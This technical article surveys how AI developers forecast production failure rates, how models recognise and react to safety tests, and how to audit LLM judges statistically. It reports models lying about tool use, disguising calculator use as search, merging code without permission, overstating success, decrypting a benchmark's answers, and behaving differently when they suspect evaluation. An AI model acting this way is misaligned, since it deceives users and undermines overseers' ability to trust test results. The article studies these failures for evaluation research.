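Using one judge throughout makes the two rates comparable, but it also hides the judge's errors. If the judge missed half of all cases both before and after the release, the forecast would look perfect even though both rates would be half their true values. The experiment therefore tests how well OpenAI can predict its judge's verdicts. Finding the true rates would also require humans to check those verdicts.

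### Three comparisons across four releases

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, released between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business customers, API traffic, conversations with file attachments and users who hadn't agreed to let OpenAI use their data, so its forecasts provide little information about those groups.

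The researchers tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool. In one of them, calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

Forecast and actual rates for the three later releases correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some failures are hundreds of times more common than others, so almost any sensible forecast would produce a high correlation. Williams and colleagues therefore compared their method with two simpler ones.

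One baseline assumes that each failure will be as common as it was with the previous model. The other uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of production prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These prompts cover only nine of the 20 categories. They also exaggerate failure rates by design, so the researchers converted the results into production rates by fitting a line for each category to data from only three earlier models.

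When the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties in the extremism category, where the test had recorded no failures for any model. These ties are a real weakness, because a test that always returns zero is no use for forecasting. In the remaining 10 cases, deployment simulation has only a small lead, with 9 correct predictions against 7.

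### The forecast for GPT-5.4

The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered new ones on 20 April 2026, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the production results until the next day, so the team made the revised forecasts without knowing the outcome.

This table shows some of the results, as failures per 100,000 replies.

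| Type of failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

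The method's best result is its forecast for lying about tools. The rate tripled between releases, so relying on the old rate would have missed the increase. Its worst result is for calculator hacking, where the forecast was too low by a factor of 21 and got the direction of the change wrong.

To compare the methods formally, the researchers scored each forecast *p* against the *K* failures that the judge found in *N* real replies:

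score = −[ *K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*) ] / *N*

A lower score means the forecast gave the observed count a higher probability. Deployment simulation beat the old rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it was better). Common failures affect this average most, so one category can determine which method scores better. Fabricated facts alone put deployment simulation behind by 0.00100, more than its total deficit of 0.00065.

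Deployment simulation was a better forecast than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. Splitting the categories this way favours simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly where rates changed, and nobody knows in advance which categories those will be. Still, a company runs safety tests largely to find out what has changed, which it can't learn from the old rate.

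Deployment simulation beat Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories. The p-value for this advantage was 0.13 for the forecasts made before the release and 0.006 for the revised ones. After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found a mistake that had weakened the Challenging Prompts baseline, and correcting it brought the p-value to 0.047. They say this last result shouldn't count as confirmation of their hypothesis. They also corrected a wrong GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts (74 instead of 267.7), which had made their method look better on average than the old rate.

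### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the replay software differs from the live product or because the old conversations differ from the new ones. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own production conversations (5.4 → 5.4). Apart from chance, this should reproduce the production rate exactly, so any systematic difference must come from the replay setup. The errors multiply:

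forecast / actual = (5.4 → 5.2 rate / 5.4 → 5.4 rate) × (5.4 → 5.4 rate / actual)

The middle ratio measures the effect of using old conversations, and the last ratio measures the effect of the setup. These effects can cancel out, so a forecast may be close partly by luck.

The setup caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect setup, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated the replies with different software from production, and it has since fixed this. The fix may improve later forecasts, but the paper doesn't report a new release forecast with the corrected software.

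Replaying more recent conversations might also improve the predictions. The GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January, and the GPT-5.4 measurements didn't begin until 12 March. In a typical category, failure rates varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next. Some of this weekly variation may come from changes to ChatGPT's system prompt rather than from users.

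### What replay misses

A replay ends after one reply, so it doesn't show whether the user would have gone on to correct the new model, argue with it or trust it with something more serious. The prefix also contains the old model's replies, and the new model may pick up their tone or build on their mistakes. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

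Comparing 5.4 → 5.2 with 5.4 → 5.4 captures some of these effects, because GPT-5.4's own prefixes include users' reactions to its earlier replies. The worst-case factor of 2.5 is reassuring, but these two models were similar products released a few months apart. A model with new abilities will attract new requests, and this change in the mix of requests can alter the overall failure rate even if the replay measured every kind of request perfectly.

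A replay is likely to miss very rare failures. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then reweighting the results, as evaluators can do with slices of a benchmark. Oversampling works only if the old conversations contain something that would trigger the failure.

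The audit for unknown kinds of failure also has a detection limit. In the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, a failure with a rate of 0.003% would appear about 20 times on average, and almost certainly at least ten times. The researchers assumed that the audit would notice any failure that appeared at least ten times. It found nothing new in GPT-5.4's production traffic. The only support for the assumption is a retrospective test, in which the audit found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. This is thin evidence of the audit's sensitivity, because the test covered only one failure, which was fairly common.

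### Agents with simulated tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder because its next step depends on files and websites that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another LLM, GPT-5.4, simulate the tools' responses.

They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used its coding agent, Codex. The simulator had access to the original session, including any failed connections. It also had a copy of the code as it stood at the time and could run commands on it. It could search a database of past tool responses and read, but not change, some network services.

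In a test of realism, GPT-5.4 saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation used none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it used all of them, about what guessing would produce.

The result shows that the simulation can fool GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 also ran the simulation and might overlook its own habits. Better evidence is that replaying GPT-5.4 on its own sessions gave failure rates similar to the real ones. The paper also gives forecasts for GPT-5.5, but not the actual rates needed to check them. All the sessions came from OpenAI staff, and the team used only sessions for which it had the complete code, so other companies' agents could be harder to simulate.

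### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators can't see OpenAI's logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, could substitute for those logs. Its conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, when volunteers used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free in return for sharing what they wrote. About 67% of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

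The researchers took about 100,000 of these conversations and had five models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, write new final replies. They graded the replies for 19 kinds of failure and compared the rates with OpenAI's production figures. The correlation was 0.65. For 95% of the forecasts, the error was at most 1.04 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 11. If the forecast is 10 failures per 100,000 replies, the actual rate is likely to be between 0.9 and 110.

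Most forecasts were much closer than that. In Williams and colleagues' version of the test, which covered three models, forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent production data. Replaying WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in production, even though the WildChat volunteers had never used a model that did it. Replaying conversations that are two or three years old can therefore expose a new model's own faults.

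OpenAI's judge detects dishonesty using the reasoning a model produces before it answers, which outsiders usually can't read. Hiding this reasoning from the judge raised Sheahan and Carroll's average error for the eight misalignment categories only from 3.6× to 4.0×. The increase was concentrated in cases where a model conceals its uncertainty. The error for these cases roughly tripled, because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

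Sheahan and Carroll link six categories to agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting what work has been done, and report that WildChat's errors were about 37 times larger in these than in the other categories. That number is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6× across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. An error factor can't be less than 1, so the six could average at most (8 × 3.6 − 2) / 6, or about 4.5×. The two figures presumably come from different calculations. A measure that allows for small counts also showed significantly larger errors in the agent-related categories, so the weakness is real, but its size is unclear.

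Newer public data may help predict how agents behave. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce, drawn from the public SWE-chat dataset and from Transluce's own staff. An LLM judge found severe cases of agents evading review, for example by merging code without permission, in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.0% of Transluce's. It found severe overselling, in which the agent claims more success than it had, in 1.8% and 0.1% respectively. Zhang didn't replay the sessions with new models, but the difference between the two sources suggests that a forecast for agents could depend heavily on whose sessions the evaluator replays.

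Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies as misaligned. For 11 of the models, they could compare the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether the rankings agree because ordinary chats reveal serious risks or because both tests mostly measure general quality. The models' wide range of release dates may also have raised the agreement, as it does for benchmark rankings. Nobody has checked the WildChat forecasts against production data from the other three developers.

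### Which decisions this accuracy supports

A company can use forecasts with errors of this size to decide which failures to work on first. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content (322 against 4.6 per 100,000 replies). If each forecast were off by a factor of two or three, as is typical for WildChat, the order wouldn't change. The 70-fold difference would disappear only if both forecasts were off by the full factor of 11, in opposite directions.

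Planning requires more precise predictions. Suppose a service sends 10 million replies a day and is predicted to have 20 failures per 100,000, or 2,000 a day. If that prediction were off by a factor of 1.75, the average error for recent production data, the real number would be roughly 1,100 or 3,500, and a manager could probably use the estimate to hire reviewers. If it were off by a factor of 11, the real number would be roughly 180 or 22,000.

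A release gate with a fixed limit is even more demanding. Suppose the limit is 10 failures per 100,000 replies. To be fairly sure of staying below it, an evaluator using WildChat would need a forecast under 0.9 per 100,000. A test of 100,000 conversations would therefore have to produce no failures. Even that result could be due to chance, because a failure with a true rate of 3 per 100,000 has a 5% chance of not appearing. The evaluator would need a larger sample or better data.

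Choosing between two versions of a model is somewhat easier, since both can answer the same prefixes and some of the errors will affect them equally. But replaying WildChat conversations identified the version with the lower production rate only 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which is too inaccurate to choose between versions with similar rates. Replaying recent production data was more accurate, predicting the direction of change correctly 84% of the time across all categories when the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For smaller changes, a company would do better to wait for a limited live trial.

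This accuracy does not help with failures so harmful that even one is unacceptable. Developers still need tests that deliberately try to provoke them.

### Evaluation awareness

A model may recognise those deliberate tests, which is a separate threat from unrepresentative questions. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* gives the example of a cybersecurity test so realistic that the model believes it is in real use. The result may still not hold if the company deploys the model in a different kind of security work. Conversely, a test could match the real job in every detail that matters and still fail because the model recognised it from one odd file name.

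To measure how recognisable tests are, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of production conversations. The clues were often crude, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Some of the production conversations it mislabelled came from users who were testing the model or asking for help with school assignments.

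Being able to spot a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In two groups of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, GPT-5.2 mentioned being evaluated in its reasoning in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in production. For replayed conversations, every measure of awareness in the study was within a factor of 2.6 of its production value, as expected, since the text is nearly the same in both. The comparison used GPT-5.2 on its own conversations, so it doesn't show whether a successor would notice that another model had written the earlier replies.

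A model's awareness of being tested matters most when it changes what the model does. In an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2's behaviour, Anthropic measured whether the model's internal activity showed that it was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts met this standard, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly says which way the choices changed or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether the audit made the model look safer or less safe than it is.

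### Safety tests can look worse or better than production

OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared agents' success rates in safety tests with their success rates on comparable decisions in production. The agents worked on long tasks in which they met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests, although one might expect a model to behave better when it suspects it is being tested. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose.

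That pattern alone doesn't show that the wrong idea caused the failures, since the test situations may simply have been harder. Hsu and Arnesen therefore changed what they told the agents. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated had no significant effect. Telling it the correct objective of the test raised its success rate substantially, and telling it an incorrect one lowered the rate. An agent that thinks the objective is to finish the job no matter what might, for example, ignore a warning it would heed in real use. The intervention shows that beliefs about the objective can change the results, but not that they explain the whole gap between tests and production.

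*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* supports the same distinction in an open model, Qwen3-32B. The model was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply when its reasoning described a prompt as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described the prompt as a test of its boundaries. Recording only whether a model recognised a test would miss this difference.

Other experiments found that models behave better when they think they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding it reduced such behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, using a task that tempts a model to cheat. Adding the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent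 behaviour" at the start reduced the share of attempts in which Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%.

Hsu and Arnesen found that merely announcing a test made no difference. This result may differ because peralice's sentence also hints at the objective, by saying that the benchmark measures behaviour, and because the models were different. In addition, peralice calls the results very tentative. The contrast between two successive Fable models is a good reason not to assume that last year's finding about test awareness applies to this year's model.

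A model that recognises a test can also get a score that overstates its ability. BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model worked out that it was taking this test and decrypted the answers. Customers' questions have no answer key to decrypt, so those successes don't measure the research skills the model would need in production.

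This gap, like the one between API and chat product, can run in either direction, so subtracting a fixed amount does not correct for it. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists remedies including more realistic tests, less information about evaluations in the training data, and suppressing the awareness itself. Given the Qwen result, suppression has a drawback, because it may remove a belief that made the model more careful along with one that made it less careful. Running the same test with and without a cue at least shows how much that model's behaviour depends on the cue.

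OpenAI has begun to track the gap between its safety tests and production, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes deployment simulation among its current methods. Almost all the production figures behind this work come from OpenAI, which also built the models and the judges. In November 2026, Transluce announced that its staff would spend six weeks at OpenAI examining how well the company's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

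## Human audits where models or graders disagree

Most automatic scores for free-text answers, like OpenAI's forecasts, depend on an LLM judge whose mistakes can go unnoticed. To learn how far to trust the scores, people have to grade some answers themselves. They can rarely read more than a few hundred out of many thousands, so evaluators often give them the answers that automatic systems disagree on. This finds mistakes quickly but can't show how common they are.

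### Building a disagreement slice

An evaluator can send each input to two or three models and compare their conclusions, such as the queue each model chooses for a ticket. Two models almost never write the same sentences, so for free text the evaluator needs to compare something narrower, like whether each answer offers the customer a refund.

The evaluator can also have two judges grade one model's answers. The judges may disagree about the grade even when the answer is good. Repeating a run with the same model or switching the inference backend can also expose unstable answers.

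Maiorano's proposed audit also includes close gate decisions and extreme latencies, although neither is strictly a disagreement. An answer that scores 0.79 against a threshold of 0.80 might pass if the judge graded it again, and a very slow reply may turn out to be truncated.

The evaluator should set these rules before anyone reads the answers, and put each answer in exactly one group. The choice of models also affects which cases are in the slice. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a benchmark about inferring a speaker's attributes from text, deliberately included many cases where Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed with the original labels, and then tested Claude on them. The paper warns that this may bias Claude's scores.

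### How to divide 400 reviews

Suppose two judges check 10,000 stored answers from a service. They both accept 9,000 and disagree about the other 1,000. Unknown to the evaluator, 40% of the disputed answers and 3% of the agreed ones are wrong. That makes 400 + 270 = 670 errors, or 6.7% of all answers.

A reviewer who reads only disputed answers will find errors in two out of five, compared with one in fifteen for answers picked at random. But after reading all 1,000 disputed answers, the reviewer will still have missed 270 of the 670 errors and won't know how many errors there are in total. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai et al., 2026) gives a formula for what such a partial audit establishes without further assumptions. In this example, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 4%, if every unread answer is right, to 94%, if every one is wrong.

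To estimate the overall rate, the evaluator has to draw a random sample from each group (statisticians call the groups strata) and weight each result by the group's share of all answers. This is the stratified estimator:

estimated error rate = sum over groups of *W* × *p*

*W* is the group's share of all answers, and *p* is the error rate in its sample. If the evaluator reads 100 disputed answers and finds 40 errors, and reads 300 agreed answers and finds 9, the estimate is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 3% = 6.7%. Dividing the 49 errors by the 400 reviews would give 12.3%, because disputed answers make up a quarter of the sample but a tenth of all answers.

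With *n* reviews in each group, the standard error is

√( sum of *W*² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n* ) = √( 0.1² × 0.40 × 0.60 / 100 + 0.9² × 0.03 × 0.97 / 300 ) = 1.0 point

A simple random sample of 400 answers would have a standard error of √(0.067 × 0.933 / 400) = 1.25 points. A simple random sample would need about 610 answers to match the stratified sample's precision.

The split of 100 and 300 comes from a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. Under Neyman allocation, as *TS-Neyman* (2026) describes it, each group's sample is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its results. For grades of right or wrong, the standard deviation is √(*p* × (1 − *p*)):

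disputed answers: 1,000 × √(0.40 × 0.60) = 490

agreed answers: 9,000 × √(0.03 × 0.97) = 1,535

The agreed group therefore gets 76% of the reviews (1,535 / 2,025), or about 300. Disputed answers vary more, but the agreed group is nine times as large, so a one-point mistake in its error rate shifts the overall estimate nine times as far as the same mistake for the disputed group.

| Use of 400 reviews | Disputed | Agreed | Errors found, on average | Standard error |
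|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed answers only | 400 | 0 | 160 | no estimate |
| Equal split | 200 | 200 | 86 | 1.14 points |
| Neyman allocation | 100 | 300 | 49 | 1.01 points |
| Proportional to group size | 40 | 360 | 27 | 1.12 points |
| Simple random sample | about 40 | about 360 | 27 | 1.25 points |

A team that wants to fix as many errors as possible should review disputed answers. If it has to report an error rate, it should instead spend most of its reviews on answers that nobody disputes.

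Neyman's rule is hard to apply in practice because it requires the error rates that the audit is meant to measure. If the team mistakenly believes that only one agreed answer in 1,000 is wrong, the rule sends 253 reviews to the disputed answers, and the standard error rises to 1.30 points, slightly worse than a simple random sample. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found the same risk in real data, where unequal allocation sometimes helped but could increase the error when automatic scores were confident on answers where human grades varied. They recommend starting with samples proportional to group size.

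Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions by the model's stated confidence and tested several ways to divide human labels among the groups. With 200 labels, an equal split gave a typical error of 4.56 points, compared with 2.46 for proportional sampling and 2.41 for Neyman allocation. The equal split put too many labels in small groups, which made it worse than a simple random sample, whose error would be about 2.8 points by the usual formula.

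Real gains are often smaller than in the worked example, where proportional sampling cuts the mean squared error to 80% of its value under simple random sampling and Neyman allocation cuts it to 66%. For a test on exam questions, *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports errors of 91% of the simple random sampling value with proportional sampling and 84% with a version of Neyman allocation that uses a smaller model to estimate the variation.

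### Models make the same mistakes

If models erred independently, two of them would rarely give the same wrong answer, and the items they agreed on would need little checking. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing a judge with a stronger one from a rival company therefore may not make its errors more independent.

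Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 pairs was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong. With independent errors, the figure would have been about 0.02%. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, *k* judges are worth

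*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

independent votes.

When at least one judge dissented, the panel's majority was wrong 37% of the time. That is close to the 40% in the worked example, but the unanimous answers were wrong about three times as often as the example's agreed ones, and the disagreement slice was much larger. The slice held 681 pairs and about 250 of the panel's 280 errors, so a reviewer who read only those pairs would have caught 90% of the errors but would have had to read two-thirds of the data. Adding judges to a panel can only enlarge the slice, which leaves fewer errors among the unanimous answers but gives reviewers more to read.

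How often unanimous answers are wrong depends heavily on the task, so an evaluator can't take their error rate from someone else's study. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were never unanimously wrong on 530 mathematics problems, but they were on 6 of the 198 GPQA problems. In one of those six, all four gave an energy per mole while the answer key gave the same energy per gram, so a human reviewer might well have accepted the models' answer. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight candidate answers to each medical question. On three benchmarks, between 13% and 22% of the unanimous answers were wrong, and on a much harder one, 79% were.

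Shared errors also limit the accuracy of majority voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 models had the right answer for 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often picked a wrong answer.

*Unanimously Wrong* reports a more promising test, in which researchers searched for evidence against each unanimous answer and asked the question again with that evidence in the prompt. Between 14% and 27% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 3% to 6% of the right ones. Instructing the model to play devil's advocate, without adding evidence, changed none of 746 answers. An evaluator could add the answers that change to the disagreement slice, but this would miss most of the wrong ones.

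### Carrying out the audit

A program should sample answers at random from each group, then shuffle them together. The reviewers shouldn't see which model wrote an answer, how the judges graded it or which group it came from. A reviewer who knows that an answer is disputed will probably look harder for a fault, which would exaggerate the difference between the groups.

The reviewers also need written criteria that cover borderline cases, such as whether an answer that states the refund policy correctly but gives an out-of-date phone number counts as an error. A trial on about 20 answers usually turns up several such cases. The team can then revise the criteria and discard the trial grades.

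Two people then grade the answers independently, and a third settles the differences. This doubles the cost, so some teams have the second person grade only part of the sample. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users contradict them, one expert labelled 320 replies and another labelled 100 of them without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that, under certain assumptions and with a large enough budget, labelling more items is better than labelling the same items again. But a team that never has two people grade the same answer can't measure how consistent its reviewers are.

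*AudioProcessBench* (2026), which looks for mistakes in models' reasoning about audio, sorted reasoning records by how far two LLM annotators agreed and had two people check 200 of them. The people agreed with each other on the position of errors more than 95% of the time, and the paper takes this as a sign that agreement between the LLMs is reliable. But two people can agree that both LLMs are wrong, so the useful figure would be how often the people agreed with the LLMs. The paper also discarded disputed records that three people all labeled differently. This makes the benchmark cleaner, but in an audit it would leave some of the hardest cases out of the error rate.

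The usual measure of agreement between two reviewers is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose the two reviewers reject the same 30 of the 100 disputed answers and accept the same 45, so they agree on 75%. One rejects 40 answers in total and the other rejects 45. If each had rejected that many at random, they would have agreed on 0.40 × 0.45 + 0.60 × 0.55 = 51% of the answers on average. Kappa is then (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.49.

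Suppose that each reviewer rejects ten of the 300 agreed answers, and that they have five rejections in common. They agree on 96.7% of these answers, but chance alone would give 93.6%, so kappa is 0.48. This is almost the same as for the disputed answers, although the reviewers differ on a quarter of those and only a thirtieth of the agreed ones. The evaluator should therefore report raw agreement beside kappa for each group separately, using the grades from before any discussion.

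### Correcting a judge's score

Human grades can also correct the judge's score on answers that nobody read. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) starts from the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity, which is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Suppose these are 90% and 70%. If a model is right 50% of the time, the judge will accept 0.9 × 50% + 0.3 × 50% = 60% of its answers. If a model is right 90% of the time, the judge will accept 84%. The raw score is too high for the weaker model and too low for the stronger one, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 24.

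Solving for the true accuracy gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen devised for medical screening in 1978:

accuracy = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the weak model, this is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 50%. The denominator, Youden's J, measures how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones. A small J magnifies any error in the other numbers. In the worked example, a judge that accepted everything would grade 93.3% of the answers correctly, but its J would be zero, so no correction would be possible.

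Prediction-powered inference takes another route. It starts with the judge's average over all answers and adds the average difference between human and judge grades on the reviewed ones:

accuracy = judge's average + average of (human grade − judge's grade)

If the judge accepts 84% of all answers, and people accept 6 percentage points more than the judge does in a random sample, the estimate is 90%. A refined version, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the judge gets. If the judge is useless, its weight falls towards zero and the estimate approaches the plain average of the human grades.

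Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods on public votes between Claude Opus 4 and three rival models. They used 10% of the votes for the correction to estimate the win rate among all voters. The 90% confidence intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 percentage points wide and contained the true value about as often as they should. Those from the Rogan–Gladen correction were almost useless, at 76 to 96 points wide. Intervals from the judge's raw scores were worse still, and in several cases never contained the true value.

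PPI++ may not have saved any human work here, though. Each correction used 41 to 49 human votes. The textbook formula gives an interval 23 to 26 points wide for that many votes on a close contest, without any judge.

Other tests also found that using model judges saved few human labels. Lee and colleagues tried seven judges on similar votes, and even with their correction, none would have beaten human grading alone, although one did on an easier benchmark. Choi and colleagues had eight models grade one another, and a Rogan–Gladen correction needed fewer human labels than direct auditing in only 6 of 56 pairs. Claude Sonnet 5 graded GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, yet using it would have required four times as many human labels as having people grade a random sample. Kohli reports that Dorner, Nastl and Hardt have proved that no correction can cut the human labels needed by more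 than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it grades.

Measuring a judge's sensitivity and specificity once and reusing them for every model saves human labels, but it can put models in the wrong order. Lee and colleagues show that if these two rates stay the same, their correction remains valid when the share of right answers changes, whereas prediction-powered inference does not. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen when the rates differ between models. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge and one shared correction, the estimate put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval from 19 to 49 points behind. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model got the order right but overstated Gemma's lead, at 15 points.

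Shared errors are a likely reason such corrections don't carry over. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model will accept the wrong answer, and a judge shares more mistakes with some models than with others. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. They recommend checking every model-judge pair against known answers.

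A team can avoid much of this by using the judge only to group answers and having people grade them. Liu and colleagues sorted answers into ten groups by the judge's score and sampled from each group in proportion to its size. Adding the best fixed correction afterwards reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%.

### When the reviewers are wrong or disagree

All of these methods treat the human grade as the truth, but people make mistakes. Suppose the reviewers in the worked example catch every real error but also reject 2% of the correct answers. The estimated error rate then rises from 6.7% to about 8.6%. This bias is almost twice the standard error, and more reviews won't reduce it. Most of the increase comes from the agreed group because it contains most of the correct answers.

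A second reviewer would remove many of these false alarms with little work by rechecking the rejected answers, since there would be fewer than 60 of them. But if the first reviewers also miss real errors, rechecking only the rejections would make the estimate too low, so the second reviewer should also check a random sample of the accepted answers.

Reviewers sometimes disagree because the question has no single right answer. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models with three people who had labelled the same texts. The models disagreed with the people, and with one another, mostly on texts the people also disagreed about. A set of cases chosen for disagreement will therefore include ambiguous questions as well as wrong answers, and rewriting the instructions may help more than changing the model.

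A judge can still be worse than a person when their agreement rates look alike. In the study of chatbots and contradiction, the judge's kappa with an expert was 0.52 on one question with four possible labels, and the two experts' kappa with each other was 0.54. According to the paper, much of the difficulty lies in the labels. Yet where both experts agreed, the judge matched them only 45% of the time. Merging the four labels into two raised this to 85%, so the judge was much better at the main distinction than at the finer ones.

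Pooling human grades can also hide an LLM judge's faults. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examined LLM judges of code summaries and commit messages. When the human raters disagreed, comparing the judge with their pooled label often made it appear to match or surpass people. The average of several grades is steadier than one person's grade, so a judge compared with the average faces an easier test than a person compared with one colleague.

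Reviewers can record "no clear answer" as a separate result instead of forcing a verdict. If they can't settle 20 of the 100 disputed answers, counting all 20 as wrong instead of right adds two percentage points to the overall error rate. Six unsettled answers among the 300 agreed ones would add almost as much.

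## Designing a test that supports a wider claim

The prompt, the endpoint, the time of day and the grader can each change a score. An evaluator who studies them one at a time gets several margins of error and no way to combine them. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and three colleagues developed a way to combine such errors for tests graded by human raters in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). Their generalizability theory calls each source of variation, such as raters or questions, a facet. The evaluator first measures how much error each facet causes, then works out how many raters or questions the real test needs.

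### Sampled and fixed conditions

For each facet, the evaluator must decide whether the tested conditions are a sample from a wider set or the only ones that matter. A company that will use a single prompt contract can treat the prompt as fixed, but a developer whose customers will write their own prompts must treat the test prompts as a sample. NIST draws the same distinction for questions when it separates benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy.

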